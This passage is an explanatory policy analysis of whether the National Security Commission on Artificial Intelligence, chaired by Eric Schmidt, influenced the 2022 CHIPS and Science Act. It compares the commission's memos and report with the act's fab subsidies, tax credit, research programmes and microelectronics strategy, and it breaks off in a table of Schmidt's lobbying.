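# Did the National Security Commission on AI shape the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act?

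## The claim, the commission and the act

The CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed on 9 August 2022, pays companies to make semiconductor chips in the United States. It supplied $52.7 billion for chip manufacturing and research, gave companies a tax credit for building chip factories (fabs), and raised the ceilings for federal science spending. Seventeen months earlier, a temporary advisory body called the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) had urged Congress to rebuild the country's chip manufacturing. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission.

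Since then several people, including Schmidt, have credited the commission with a part in the act. One difficulty with this claim is that the fab subsidies were already in a bill in June 2020, nine months before the commission's final report. But the act has other parts, and the commission could have affected the law without originating it.

### Versions of the claim

Schmidt made an early claim for the commission's influence in July 2021, when he told Nikkei Asia, a business magazine, that it "played a big role" in getting the United States Innovation and Competition Act (USICA) through the Senate. The Senate had passed USICA the month before. The bill combined chip funding with a large research package, and although it never became law, much of it went into the 2022 act. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* (2023) quotes the remark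 along with his promise to "continue pushing". Jeong's *Former Google CEO*, a Korean news report of what appears to be the same interview, dates it to 10 July and covers Schmidt's views on Taiwan, Samsung and China, but leaves out the remark about the Senate. Schmidt's claim concerned only the Senate's vote on a forerunner of the act, fourteen months before the act was signed.

The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group critical of Schmidt, went much further, writing that he "laid the groundwork" for the act as the commission's chair. Its main evidence is that Senator Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader, announced a $100 billion technology plan in 2019 and said he had "received input" from Schmidt. That plan became the Endless Frontier Act of 2020, a research bill with no subsidies for chip factories. The group wrongly counted the $52 billion of chip money among the Endless Frontier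 Act's core provisions. The chip programmes came from a separate bill, and the Senate joined the two only in 2021. Schumer's remark also doesn't make clear whether Schmidt advised him as chair of the commission or as a private person. Schmidt was by then a large donor to Schumer's political allies and an investor in technology companies.

The same article contains better evidence, a press release in which Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado said that his amendments to USICA "draw on recommendations" from the commission. In it, a legislator names his source, but only for his own amendments.

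In *The Bridge Builder*, a profile of Schmidt in The Wire China, Northrop (2022) wrote that the commission's report "heavily influenced the China competition bill" and that 54 pieces of legislation from the commission's drafters had become law. She published on 12 June 2022, so none of the 54 can be part of the act, which Biden signed in August. She did not name the provisions that the report had influenced. The bill she meant was also much broader than the act. According to APCO Worldwide's *Breaking Down the CHIPS and Science Act* (2022), negotiators later cut, among other things, sanctions over the treatment of Uyghurs and a power to screen American investment in China.

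Vaguer versions of the claim have appeared in the trade press. Global Data Review's *US AI commission recommendations becoming policy* described policymakers as looking to subsidise semiconductors and to implement "other recommendations" of the commission, which suggests that the subsidies were the commission's proposal too. In April 2025 BioPharma Dive wrote that work by "an earlier commission" had helped pave the way for the CHIPS Act. It probably meant the NSCAI, because the article was about a new commission on biotechnology that Congress had modelled on the NSCAI, according to the American Institute of Physics.

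People who worked for the commission have tended to claim other kinds of influence. Paul Lekas, a former staff member, told Northrop that its work "redirected the conversation around AI in a geopolitical sense", which is a claim about the climate of opinion. At a public discussion in June 2023, which the Foundation for Defense of Democracies published as *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC* (2023), the commission's former executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, asked Schmidt what its successes had been. Schmidt named the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law. He said his staff had written draft legislation and that "something like two-thirds of it" was now in that law, but he did not mention chips in that answer.

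Later that year the two men signed the opening letter of *National Action Plan for United States Leadership in Advanced Compute & Microelectronics* (2023), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which Schmidt founded to carry on the commission's work. In the letter they welcome the passage of the CHIPS and Science Act but take no credit for it. This is only weak evidence against a founding role, since the letter is about what to do next, but it would have been a natural place to mention one.

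### The commission

Congress created the NSCAI in the defence policy act for fiscal year 2019, which became law in August 2018. Its task was to advise the president and Congress on how to "advance the development of artificial intelligence, machine learning, and associated technologies" for national security. It could recommend laws but not make them. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair, and the fifteen members included Andy Jassy of Amazon and Safra Catz of Oracle.

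The commission started work on 11 March 2019, according to an email from Bajraktari. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, obtained the email and other commission records through a lawsuit and published them (EPIC 2020). In the email, six weeks into the job, Bajraktari asked for approval to seek an extension of the mandate from October 2020 to March 2021. Schmidt and Work agreed.

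The commission began making proposals before its final report. It sent Congress an interim report in November 2019 and then issued recommendations each quarter through 2020. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* explained that holding ideas back for a year would not serve the national interest, and that the "authorization and budget timelines in 2020" offered a chance to contribute. In other words, the commissioners wanted to get their proposals into that year's defence bill. They partly succeeded. In testimony to Congress in 2020, the NSCAI pointed to its own recommendations in the pending bill. The 2020 memos therefore matter for tracing the commission's influence on chip policy, as does the better-known final report.

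That report came out on 1 March 2021. Federal Budget IQ's *AI Commission Makes Bold Funding Recommendations* (2021) puts its length at 752 pages. One of its sixteen chapters covers chips. In the chapter summary of NSCAI's *The Final Report*, the commissioners warned that the United States was losing its edge in microelectronics. They wanted it to stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries and to "revitalize domestic semiconductor fabrication". The appendices include draft legislative language and a table of funding recommendations, which can be compared with what Congress enacted.

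The commission closed on 1 October 2021. SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) announced its successor four days later. Northrop reported that roughly a dozen of the commission's staff, including Bajraktari, moved to SCSP. USICA was then stalled in the House of Representatives, and the commission no longer existed during the ten months of bargaining that followed. Schmidt did a good deal for the bill in 2022, but he did it as a private citizen backed by a non-profit organisation.

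### What is in the act

Congress usually spends money in two steps. First, an authorisation creates a programme or sets a ceiling on its spending. This gives the agency permission to act but no money, which a separate appropriation must provide.

Congress authorised and funded the fab subsidies in separate laws, nineteen months apart. Section 9902 of the defence policy law for fiscal year 2021 (the FY2021 NDAA) authorised the Commerce Department to give financial help to companies that build or equip fabs, but provided no money. The CHIPS and Science Act then appropriated $39 billion for that programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). By the end of January 2025, the department had promised up to $30.7 billion of it to 19 companies for 40 projects.

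Another $11 billion went to research, including the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a public-private centre that the FY2021 NDAA had also authorised. Defence uses of chips received $2 billion, and international and workforce programmes received $700 million, bringing the total to $52.7 billion. This total excludes a further $1.5 billion for wireless technology.

The tax credit needs no annual appropriation and has no fixed budget. A company that invested $10 billion in a qualifying fab could take 25%, or $2.5 billion, off its tax bill. If it owed less than that, the Treasury would pay it the difference. Congress raised the rate to 35% in 2025.

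Most of the science spending, by contrast, was authorised but not appropriated. APCO Worldwide put it at $170 billion over five years, with $81 billion for the National Science Foundation, $50 billion for energy programmes and nearly $10 billion for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its statement that the act "commits over $280 billion" is too strong, since most of that sum consists of ceilings that later Congresses did not have to fund. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators was still asking, in *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, for money for the act's accounts "not yet fully funded". Any influence the commission had on the amounts authorised did not guarantee that Congress would provide the money.

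The act took just over two years to assemble:

| Date | Measure | What it did about chips |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Members of both chambers introduce the CHIPS for America Act (S. 3933 and H.R. 7178) | Proposed federal support for fabs, with a larger tax credit than the final one |
| 1 January 2021 | Congress enacts the FY2021 NDAA over President Trump's veto | Authorised the fab subsidies and chip research; no money and no tax credit |
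| 8 June 2021 | The Senate passes USICA, 68–32 | Added about $52 billion for those programmes to the Endless Frontier Act |
| 4 February 2022 | The House passes its own version, the America COMPETES Act | Offered similar chip money, with different research and trade provisions |
| 27–28 July 2022 | The Senate (64–33) and the House (243–187) pass the CHIPS and Science Act | Appropriated $52.7 billion and created the 25% tax credit |

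The commission published its final report between the events in the second and third rows, after Congress had created the chip programmes but before it had funded them. The report cannot have caused anything in the first two rows, though the commission's earlier memos might have.

The final act passed as H.R. 4346, which began in July 2021 as an unrelated bill to fund Congress's own operations. The Senate replaced its contents a year later, so the origins of the chip provisions can't be traced through the bill's early history.

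### Four meanings of "shaped"

A commission can shape a law by originating an idea in it. Showing this requires a commission document that contains the proposal and predates the first bill to include it. Preferably, there would also be some sign that the bill's sponsors had seen the document. For the fab subsidies, the document would have to date from before June 2020.

A commission can also supply the wording or dollar amounts for someone else's idea. Evidence of this would be a distinctive phrase, an unusual definition or a sum of money that appears in both the commission's draft and the statute but in no earlier bill. A senator's statement like Bennet's would also suffice for the provisions it covers.

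Endorsing an existing proposal is a weaker contribution and by far the easiest to establish. It requires showing only that the commission recommended a programme or bill already before Congress, not that the endorsement made any difference.

In 2021 Schmidt claimed that the commission had helped to win votes, which is the hardest kind of influence to demonstrate. Letters, testimony and newspaper articles prove that it tried, but proof that it succeeded would have to come from members who changed their minds and said why, or from the people counting votes. The commission would also have had to win over many senators to decide the outcome. USICA passed with eight votes more than the sixty needed to end debate in the Senate, so by that measure it would have had to bring in nine. It may have helped earlier, by keeping the bill alive or making it respectable to Republicans, but that sort of help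 leaves little evidence. Schmidt described another such route at the 2023 discussion, when he said that former commission staff who take government jobs become "your emissaries".

Much of the commentary skips these tests and relies on the fact that the law contained things the commission had recommended. The commission published 752 pages of recommendations on every side of technology policy, so some overlap with a large technology law was close to certain. Congress and the commission may both have drawn on the same industry proposals, or the commission may have borrowed from Congress. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari thanked members of Congress and their staff for working closely with the commission, and people who work that closely pick up each other's ideas.

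The Tech Transparency Project's article wrongly presented the act's $10 billion for regional technology hubs as an echo of calls by America's Frontier Fund, an investment fund that Schmidt helped to finance. USICA had included a programme of such hubs since April 2021, and by the article's own dates, an employee of Schmidt's philanthropy did not incorporate the fund until that September.

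## Where the factory subsidies and tax credit came from

Two of the commission's publications predate the CHIPS for America Act of June 2020, so either could have been a source for the fab subsidies or the tax credit. They are its first quarterly memo, from March 2020, and a paper three commissioners wrote in May on the economic effects of the pandemic. Both favor more manufacturing in the United States, but their proposals are either much smaller or much vaguer than the bill's.

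### Before the bill

In the March memo, the NSCAI focused mainly on how the government would get secure, advanced chips for its own use. It asked for $50 million to build a prototype "multi-chip package", AI chips joined in a single housing, for weapon systems. It also backed the Pentagon's existing request of about $600 million for trusted microelectronics and wanted the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to survey possible sites for a commercial fab.

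The site survey comes closest to the later subsidies. A large, advanced fab solely for government use would cost about $20 billion, so ODNI had been considering sharing a fab with a private chipmaker. Under its plan, the company would make the basic circuit elements of government chips alongside its ordinary products, and a separate secure line would add the wiring that connects those elements and gives each chip its function. The company would also pay a large part of the cost, which implies that the government would pay the rest.

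So the commission was already considering public money for a commercial fab three months before the bill. But the plan was ODNI's, and it was for a single fab to supply military and intelligence agencies. The commission asked only for the site survey, which would take 12 to 18 months to produce a cost estimate, and left open whether the government should go ahead. Neither of its two recommendations on chips included a tax credit or a subsidy open to chipmakers generally. In October, NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) described the March memo as a call for "the revitalization of domestic fabrication", which overstated the request for a survey.

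NSCAI's May paper, *Mitigating Economic Impacts of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, came out about three weeks before the bill. Commissioners Chris Darby, Gilman Louie and Jason Matheny wrote it with two staff members. They wanted Congress to create a fund to help companies in critical industries move production out of China, as Japan had just done with $2 billion. They also suggested tax breaks and guaranteed government purchases.

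The fund would have provided federal money for factories, and the proposal predates the bill. However, the fund wasn't specific to chips, and companies could have used it to move to allied countries instead of the United States. It would have done little for a company that wanted to build a new fab and had nothing in China to relocate. On chips, the three commissioners only referred readers back to the March memo. They also stated that the paper did not represent the views of the full commission, so the fund is hard to count as a commission proposal. The fund was not their own idea either, since they cited an article by Robert Atkinson, who heads a Washington think tank, in support of it.

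Chip companies were meanwhile discussing new American fabs with the government. Intel's chief executive, Bob Swan, wrote to Pentagon officials on 28 April, when the company was offering to work with the government on a commercial fab. In mid-May the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the leading contract chipmaker, announced plans to build an advanced fab in the United States. Anyone drafting a bill that spring had plenty of sources for the idea besides the commission.

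### The CHIPS for America Act

Republican John Cornyn and Democrat Mark Warner sponsored the Senate version of the bill. Republican Michael McCaul and Democrat Doris Matsui introduced the House version on 11 June 2020. Their text, the *Creating Helpful Incentives to Produce Semiconductors for America Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020), opens with the tax credit.

Under the bill, a company could claim a tax credit for a percentage of what it spent on buying or leasing chipmaking equipment and on building or upgrading the fab that housed it. The rate was 40% until the end of 2024, 30% in 2025, 20% in 2026 and zero after that. Building costs counted in the year the company incurred them, but equipment counted only in the year it entered service. The credit was refundable, like the one in the 2022 act. A day after the House introduction, SEMI (2020), a trade association for the electronics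 supply chain, announced that it "strongly supported" the credit.

The bill also offered grants for fabs. Unlike the grants Congress enacted, these would have gone to state and local governments, to match the incentives they gave chipmakers. If a state offered a company a tax abatement worth $500 million, the Commerce Department would have paid the state at least $500 million. The company first had to agree to build the fab, and the department had to find that the fab was in the national interest. If the fab was unfinished five years later, the department would take the money back.

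The FY2021 NDAA programme pays companies directly. This is an important change from the June 2020 bill, but both were meant to use federal money to make American fabs cheaper to build. The June 2020 bill is therefore the earlier source for the grants as well as the tax credit.

The bill's sponsors tried to add parts of it to the defence bill instead of waiting for it to pass on its own. Their Senate amendment appears in the Congressional Record for 29 June. A draft House amendment by Matsui, dated 17 July (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020), would have allowed incentives for the "creation, expansion, or modernization" of fabs through a consortium of American companies. The commission had not yet endorsed the bill in any of its quarterly memos.

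### The commission's endorsements

NSCAI's *Second Quarter Recommendations* (2020), dated 22 July, suggested tax credits or subsidies for American companies that bought the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. The commissioners wanted the Netherlands and Japan to use export controls to stop sales of these machines to China. American purchases would replace some of the sales that Dutch and Japanese companies lost, and would help to rebuild American chipmaking. The commissioners also suggested a federal programme to match state and local incentives.

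Both suggestions resemble parts of the CHIPS for America Act, which had been introduced six weeks earlier. The commissioners acknowledged this, writing that the bill "includes such a tax credit", and they supported it.

The commission also claimed some credit for the bill, writing that it "incorporates several of the Commission's first quarter recommendations". It gave research funding and a national laboratory and incubator for chips as examples, but did not list the tax credit or the matching grants. Commission staff worked closely with Congress and could have helped draft the bill without leaving a public record. If they had supplied the factory incentives, however, this was the obvious place to mention it.

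In October the commission formalised its support in two recommendations. By then both chambers had put parts of the bill into their versions of the defence policy law. The commission asked Congress to keep those parts in the final law and to fund them in that year's appropriations, warning that they would have no effect without money. It also noted that neither version included the 40% credit, and asked Congress to pass it separately. It copied the bill's whole schedule, including the 30% and 20% rates for 2025 and 2026, and cited a Cornyn press release as its source. It said it had "previously highlighted" such tax credits in its second-quarter memo. By its own account, its support for a chip tax credit went back to July 2020, the month after the bill was introduced.

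The commission did add arguments. In July, Intel had disclosed a delay to its next generation of chips and said it might outsource some manufacturing. The commission warned that if Intel did so, the country could lose engineering skills that would be hard to rebuild, since Intel was the last American company trying to manufacture at the leading edge. It also argued that tax breaks and research spending would not be enough without trained workers and a network of smaller suppliers.

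The commission took its cost figures from a study published the month before by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members stood to gain from the subsidies. It passed the figures on to Congress without checking them. According to the study, building and running a fab for ten years cost about 30% more in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore, and government incentives directly accounted for 40% to 70% of the gap. American incentives cut the cost of a fab by 10% to 15%, compared with 25% to 30% in those countries.

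The final report of March 2021 repeated much of this material. In its chapter on chips, the commission attributed the tax credit to the CHIPS for America Act rather than claiming it as its own idea. It also noted that the FY2021 NDAA had already authorised the chip programmes, and again took its cost comparison from the industry's study.

In its report's opening letter, which the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering carried as *National Security And Artificial Intelligence*, the commission estimated that reviving American chipmaking would take "perhaps $35 billion" in federal investment and incentives. The previous September, SIA's *Summary of Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing Report* (2020) had called for $20 billion to $50 billion in grants and tax breaks. The commission's figure is the midpoint of that range, but this may be a coincidence,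 as the letter gives no source for the number. Congress did not adopt that amount. The grants alone came to $39 billion, before the tax credit.

### From 40% to 25%

In August 2022, the CHIPS and Science Act set the credit at 25%, a lower rate than the commission wanted. A separate 2021 bill, the Facilitating American-Built Semiconductors (FABS) Act, had proposed the same rate. The CHIPS and Science Act put the credit in section 48D of the tax code. The June 2020 bill had also numbered its credit 48D, but this is weak evidence that the final text was based on that bill. The existing sections ended at 48C, so a drafter adding a new credit would naturally have chosen 48D.

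The phase-down disappeared too. *Extend the Semiconductor Sector Investment Credit* (2024), a proposal from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), describes a single 25% rate that runs to the end of 2026. Construction must start by then, but a company can still claim the credit for equipment it installs later. Congress raised the rate to 35% in the July 2025 tax law known as the One Big Beautiful Bill. The higher rate covers property that enters service after 2025, according to *CHIPS Act Incentives 2026*, a guide for manufacturers from the software vendor iFactory.

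On $10 billion of eligible spending, the bill that the commission endorsed offered a credit of $4 billion at its initial 40% rate, compared with $2.5 billion at the act's 25% rate. But the bill's rate fell over time, so slower projects would have received less, and fabs take years to build. The table shows the credit on $10 billion of equipment, assuming that construction of the fab began by the end of 2026.

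| Year the equipment enters service | June 2020 bill | 2022 act as passed | 2022 act after the 2025 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $4 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2025 | $3 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2026 | $2 billion | $2.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 2027 | Nothing | $2.5 billion | $3.5 billion |

The bill would have given a larger credit to a company that finished quickly, but the act gives more to one that installed its equipment in 2026 or later, even at the original 25%. The commission had asked for the bill's exact schedule, and Congress kept neither the opening rate nor the later reductions. The commission therefore does not appear to have supplied the terms of the credit.

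The next table compares the commission's position on each fab provision with the provision's origin and final form.

| Provision | First appearance | Commission's position | Enacted form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment tax credit | CHIPS for America Act, June 2020: 40%, falling to zero after 2026 | Supported the bill in July 2020; asked for its 40% credit in October 2020; attributed the credit to the bill in March 2021 | 25% in 2022; 35% for property entering service after 2025 |
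| Grants for fabs | CHIPS for America Act, June 2020: payments to states and local governments that match their own incentives | Suggested matching state incentives in July 2020; backed the defence bill's chip provisions in October 2020 | Payments to companies, which the FY2021 NDAA authorised |
| Money for the programmes | SIA's call for $20–50 billion in grants and tax breaks, September 2020; about $52 billion for all chip programmes in USICA, June 2021 | Asked for immediate funding in October 2020; "perhaps $35 billion" in March 2021 | $39 billion for fabs, within a total of $52.7 billion, in 2022 |

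### Did the endorsements keep the proposals alive?

The commission more plausibly helped keep the proposals alive. By October 2020 it had identified that the chip programmes had no money and that the defence bill left out the tax credit, the two gaps the 2022 act would fill. Congress had still filled neither when the commission's final report came out five months later. Authorised programmes can go unfunded for years, so repeated requests for the money from a respected national security body could have helped secure it.

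Many others were also asking for the subsidies and the tax credit. The NSCAI itself noted in October that the credit was in the draft HEALS Act, the pandemic relief package that Senate Republicans had proposed in July, before the commission complained that the credit was missing from the defence bill. SIA had asked for grants and tax breaks in September. *Semiconductors*, an October 2020 briefing from the Congressional Research Service, lists two chip bills before Congress, the CHIPS for America Act and the American Foundries Act. The FABS Act, a separate bill for the credit, followed in 2021. With this much support in Congress and the industry, both proposals seem likely to have survived without the commission.

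The commission wanted Congress to fund the programmes in the appropriations for fiscal year 2021, but Congress did not provide the money until almost two years later. Congress did keep the chip provisions in the defence law, as the commission had asked, but both chambers had already voted for versions that contained them.

A committee report, hearing or floor speech would be much better evidence if a member had given the commission's advice in it as a reason to fund the grants or restore the credit, as Bennet did for his own amendments to USICA. When staff prepared a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on microelectronics in the next Congress, one of their main questions was how far the CHIPS for America Act met the country's needs. They were measuring the policy against the sponsors' bill, although members could still have taken arguments for it from the commission.

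## Research, wireless and science provisions

The evidence that the commission shaped the act is much stronger for some of the chip research provisions than for the fab subsidies. In March 2020, three months before the CHIPS for America Act was introduced, the commission proposed a national strategy for microelectronics and attached draft legislation. Parts of that draft reappear almost word for word in section 9906 of the FY2021 NDAA. The CHIPS and Science Act later amended that section and funded the research programmes in it.

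### The microelectronics strategy

In its first quarterly memo, NSCAI pointed out that the United States had no national strategy to coordinate chip policy among government agencies, companies and universities. It recommended that the FY2021 NDAA require one within 180 days (Recommendation 2-5). The officials writing the strategy would also consider whether the country needed a national laboratory for chip research, with an incubator for start-ups. Fabs are few and expensive, so small chip companies have trouble getting their designs made. The incubator would have given them access to a fab, design tools and shared intellectual property.

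Section 9906, which the U.S. Code (2021) reproduces as Congress first enacted it, lists the commission's five topics for the strategy in the same order: outreach to industry and universities, research priorities, diplomacy and trade, the possible role of a laboratory or incubator, and anything else needed to meet future challenges. Some of the phrasing is identical, such as "new uses of microelectronics and components". Both texts also put the same eight officials in charge of the work, including the director of the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the US Trade Representative.

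Section 9906 also contains a small drafting error. The commission wanted a strategy and a separate plan for carrying it out, so its draft refers to "the strategy and plan". Congress kept only the strategy, but the section still refers to "the strategy and plan required under this subparagraph". Whoever wrote the section was probably adapting the commission's draft or something based on it.

The likely route was through the House. For its July 2020 session on the defence bill, the House Armed Services Committee (2020) listed an amendment from Democrat Jim Langevin as "NSCAI Recommendations for NDAA". It described another, from Republican Elise Stefanik, as a package of the commission's recommendations on AI and emerging technologies. Langevin and Stefanik led the subcommittee on emerging threats. The committee's one-line descriptions don't mention chips, but the House bill contained a microelectronics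 provision, section 247. Judging by the references in *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2020), given that September, sections 241 to 249 all correspond to recommendations of the commission, so section 247 probably came from the commission too.

Similar wording in the commission's draft and the House bill supports the case for the commission's influence. The draft called for a study of the "feasibility, utility, efficacy, and cost" of a national laboratory. According to *FY21 NDAA* (Thomas 2020), the House bill called for a study of the laboratory's "feasibility, usefulness, efficacy, and cost". The final law kept the study in section 276, according to the American Institute of Physics, and section 9906 refers back to it. Schmidt and colleagues testified that the House's strategy provision "more closely reflects the Commission's recommendations" than the Senate's.

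Congress did change the proposal in important ways:

| | Commission's draft, March 2020 | Section 9906, January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the strategy | A panel chaired by the Commerce Secretary; the Defense Department writes a separate military strategy | A subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, a White House coordinating body; no chair named |
| Deadline | 180 days after the panel is set up, which must happen within 30 days | None; a progress briefing within a year and an update at least every five years |
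| Trade | Export controls on chipmaking machines, action against foreign subsidies, removal of harmful US trade barriers | "The role of diplomacy and trade", without details |
| Manufacturing | Mostly a matter for the military strategy | Part of the national strategy, along with the workforce |

The missing deadline mattered because the commission's timetable would have produced a national strategy by the end of July 2021. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategy on Microelectronics Research* (2024) came out in March 2024, more than two and a half years later.

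The commission's draft is older than the CHIPS for America Act, so its wording can't have come from that bill. The wording could still have come from Congress, because committee staff may have helped with the drafting. Schmidt and colleagues testified that they had decided to issue recommendations during 2020 "in coordination with" the armed services committees. But the commission's version came first on the public record, and two members of Congress named the commission as the source of their amendments.

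NSCAI probably supplied much of the text that Congress used to require a federal chip strategy, but it did not invent the idea. In the memo, NSCAI said that the strategy could draw on a 2017 report on semiconductor leadership by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) and a 2019 study by the Defense Science Board. Congress had already ordered the Defense Department, in the defence law for fiscal year 2017, to write a strategy for secure access to chips, and the commission wanted to extend that work to the rest of the government. It modelled the laboratory on the Energy Department's existing research hubs, though it wanted something much larger.

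That text was already law before the CHIPS and Science Act. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code show that the 2022 act made only two small additions to the strategy's topics, on organic and inorganic materials and on workforce development. The act's larger changes to section 9906 were to the research programmes, including allowing them to make awards for construction.

### The National Semiconductor Technology Center

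The best known of those programmes is the National Semiconductor Technology Center. Section 9906 required the Commerce Department to set it up, once Congress provided the money, as a consortium of government and industry that would research and prototype advanced chips. The center would also create an investment fund for start-ups.

The center resembles the commission's laboratory and incubator, most closely in its help for start-ups. The commission may have had the center in mind in July 2020, when it listed a laboratory and incubator among the ideas that the CHIPS for America Act had taken from it. But the commission had asked only for a study of whether a laboratory was worth building, and it imagined a hub for federal research and government expertise. Congress authorised a partnership with industry without waiting for a study. It also kept the laboratory study in the same law, which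 suggests that it saw the laboratory and the center as different things. The commission therefore has a weaker claim to the center than to the strategy.

PCAST, another advisory body, also supported aid for chip start-ups. In September 2022, it recommended an investment fund of about $500 million at the center, along with access to prototyping facilities and tools, according to the White House announcement *PCAST Releases Report on Revitalizing the U.S. Semiconductor Ecosystem* (OSTP, 2022).

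The center barely exists in 2026. The Commerce Department had awarded $7.4 billion to Natcast, a non-profit, to run it. Natcast signed up 200 companies and academic institutions and began work on three research facilities. In August 2025 the department cancelled the award, saying the government had broken federal law in establishing Natcast. Natcast then laid off its entire staff. In *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the lost administrative costs at $64.1 million.

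In April 2026 the department issued a new charter, under which it will run the center itself. According to GAO, the charter lacks a detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements. Section 9906 requires the center's research to follow the national microelectronics strategy, but the charter doesn't mention the strategy. That requirement was the main way the commission's proposal could have affected how the government spent the research money.

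### The research money

The commission's early requests for chip research were modest, totalling roughly $300 million in new money. In March 2020, NSCAI asked for $500 million a year for the Electronics Resurgence Initiative, a programme at the Pentagon's advanced research agency that was then spending $250 million to $300 million. It also asked for an extra $50 million for the NSF and $20 million for a prize competition run by the intelligence agencies' research arm. The largest request followed a 2018 Defense Science Board recommendation of $450 million.

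Thomas reported that the House defence bill that summer recommended $914 million for the National Semiconductor Technology Center in its first year, plus $300 million for chip research at the NSF and $50 million at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The total, nearly $1.3 billion for a single year, was about four times the increase the commission had requested in March.

By its final report in March 2021, the commission was asking for roughly $12 billion over five years. The 2022 act provided $11 billion. The commission's earlier request may have helped make a sum of that size seem reasonable. But the House had reached the billion-dollar scale before the commission did, and two round numbers for a similar purpose could easily be close by coincidence. The similar totals are much weaker evidence of the commission's influence than the shared wording on the strategy.

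By July 2026 the Commerce Department had cancelled research awards worth $7.8 billion, and GAO calculated that the department had spent only about 5% of the $11 billion.

### Wireless technology

The wireless money has a simpler history. In March 2020 the commission urged Congress to pass the Utilizing Strategic Allied Telecommunications Act, which offered $750 million for research on alternatives to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The commission expected AI systems to depend on 5G networks and worried that Huawei would dominate them. Much of the interest was in open radio access networks, which let an operator combine equipment from different manufacturers instead of buying a complete system from one.

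NSCAI backed the bill early, but six senators had already introduced it, and the commission credited them. They included Warner and Cornyn, who would sponsor the Senate version of the CHIPS for America Act that June. The Senate then put a Public Wireless Supply Chain Innovation Fund into its version of the defence bill, with grants of up to $50 million each. The final defence law created the fund, and the CHIPS and Science Act gave it $1.5 billion, twice the amount in the bill NSCAI had endorsed.

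### The National Technology Foundation and the Endless Frontier Act

The act's science provisions draw more on the Endless Frontier Act, which Schumer and his co-sponsors introduced in May 2020, than on the commission's work. They proposed to rename the NSF and give it a new technology directorate, with $100 billion over five years. The commission proposed its nearest equivalent, a National Technology Foundation, in its final report ten months later.

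Both proposals were meant to move discoveries out of the laboratory and into use, with a focus on a short list of important technologies. But the commission wanted a new, independent foundation alongside the NSF. In *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), the part of its final report with detailed instructions for Congress, the commission argued that the government had no organisation devoted to applied technology on the necessary scale. The Pentagon's advanced research agency did such work well, but only for national security. The new foundation would have had its own board and a unit modelled on the Pentagon agency, in which programme managers could back risky projects. Its annual budget would have risen to $20 billion by fiscal year 2026.

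The CHIPS and Science Act's provisions for the NSF don't look like the commission's proposals in structure or amount. Congress chose a directorate inside the NSF, as Schumer had proposed, and authorised $20 billion for it over five years. The commission had wanted its proposed National Technology Foundation to receive that much every year. It also wanted federal spending on non-defence AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, about two-fifths of what the act authorised for the entire NSF over five years.

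The commission had studied Schumer's bill, the Endless Frontier Act. In September 2020, Schmidt and colleagues compared five official lists of critical technologies, including the bill's, and picked out the technologies that appeared on most of them. Besides AI, they identified eight technologies. Six of these, including quantum computing and biotechnology, are also among the final report's priorities for the National Technology Foundation. At least some of the influence here seems to have run from Congress to the commission.

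Schmidt could have influenced the bill before any of this, through the input that Schumer acknowledged in 2019. But even if he suggested a new technology directorate, the commission did not include one in its first formal recommendations, in March 2020. It asked Congress to double non-defence AI research funding to $2 billion, mostly through existing agencies, and to test a shared computing resource for researchers. Schumer's remark is therefore better evidence of Schmidt's personal influence than of the commission's.

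### Bennet's amendments and AI scholarships

Bennet's press release about his USICA amendments is more direct evidence of the commission's influence, but only on the Senate's 2021 bill. It can't show that any amendment survived into the 2022 act, and his phrase "draw on recommendations" could mean anything from copying the commission's text to borrowing a general idea. Bennet and the commission also shared some priorities before USICA, since he was one of the six sponsors of the wireless bill that the commission endorsed in 2020.

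The commission was also early in proposing scholarships for AI students. CyberCorps, an existing government programme, paid for cybersecurity students' education if they agreed to work for the government for an equal period afterwards. It had supported 3,600 students since 2001, and 94% went on to government jobs. In its March 2020 memo, the commission proposed opening the programme to AI students, extending the scholarships from three years to four, and letting students begin the security clearance process at least a year before graduation.

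That summer the Senate's defence bill included an AI scholarship programme that also offered funding in exchange for government service. Schmidt and colleagues mentioned it approvingly in their testimony, but did not say that it came from them. They said the bill would "initiate" the programme, whereas the commission had wanted to expand CyberCorps to avoid extra administration. The idea of exchanging scholarships for government service was already two decades old, so a later AI scholarship provision would be evidence of the commission's influence only if it also shared details such as the fourth year of funding or the early security clearance.

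## Who got the act passed

The chip programmes were still unfunded at the start of 2021, so helping to pass the CHIPS and Science Act mostly meant persuading Congress to fund them. Schmidt worked on this from February 2021 until the final votes in July 2022. He chaired the commission for the first seven months and was a private citizen for the last ten.

### Schmidt's campaign

| Date | Action | Whose it was |
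|---|---|---|
| 23 February 2021 | Testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee | Schmidt's own, though it previewed the commission's report |
| 12 March 2021 | Testimony to two House subcommittees | The commission's |
| 13 April 2021 | Letter to President Biden | A group of former security officials; Schmidt and Work also signed |
| 9 June 2021 | Statement urging Congress to pass USICA | Schmidt and Work, while leading the commission |
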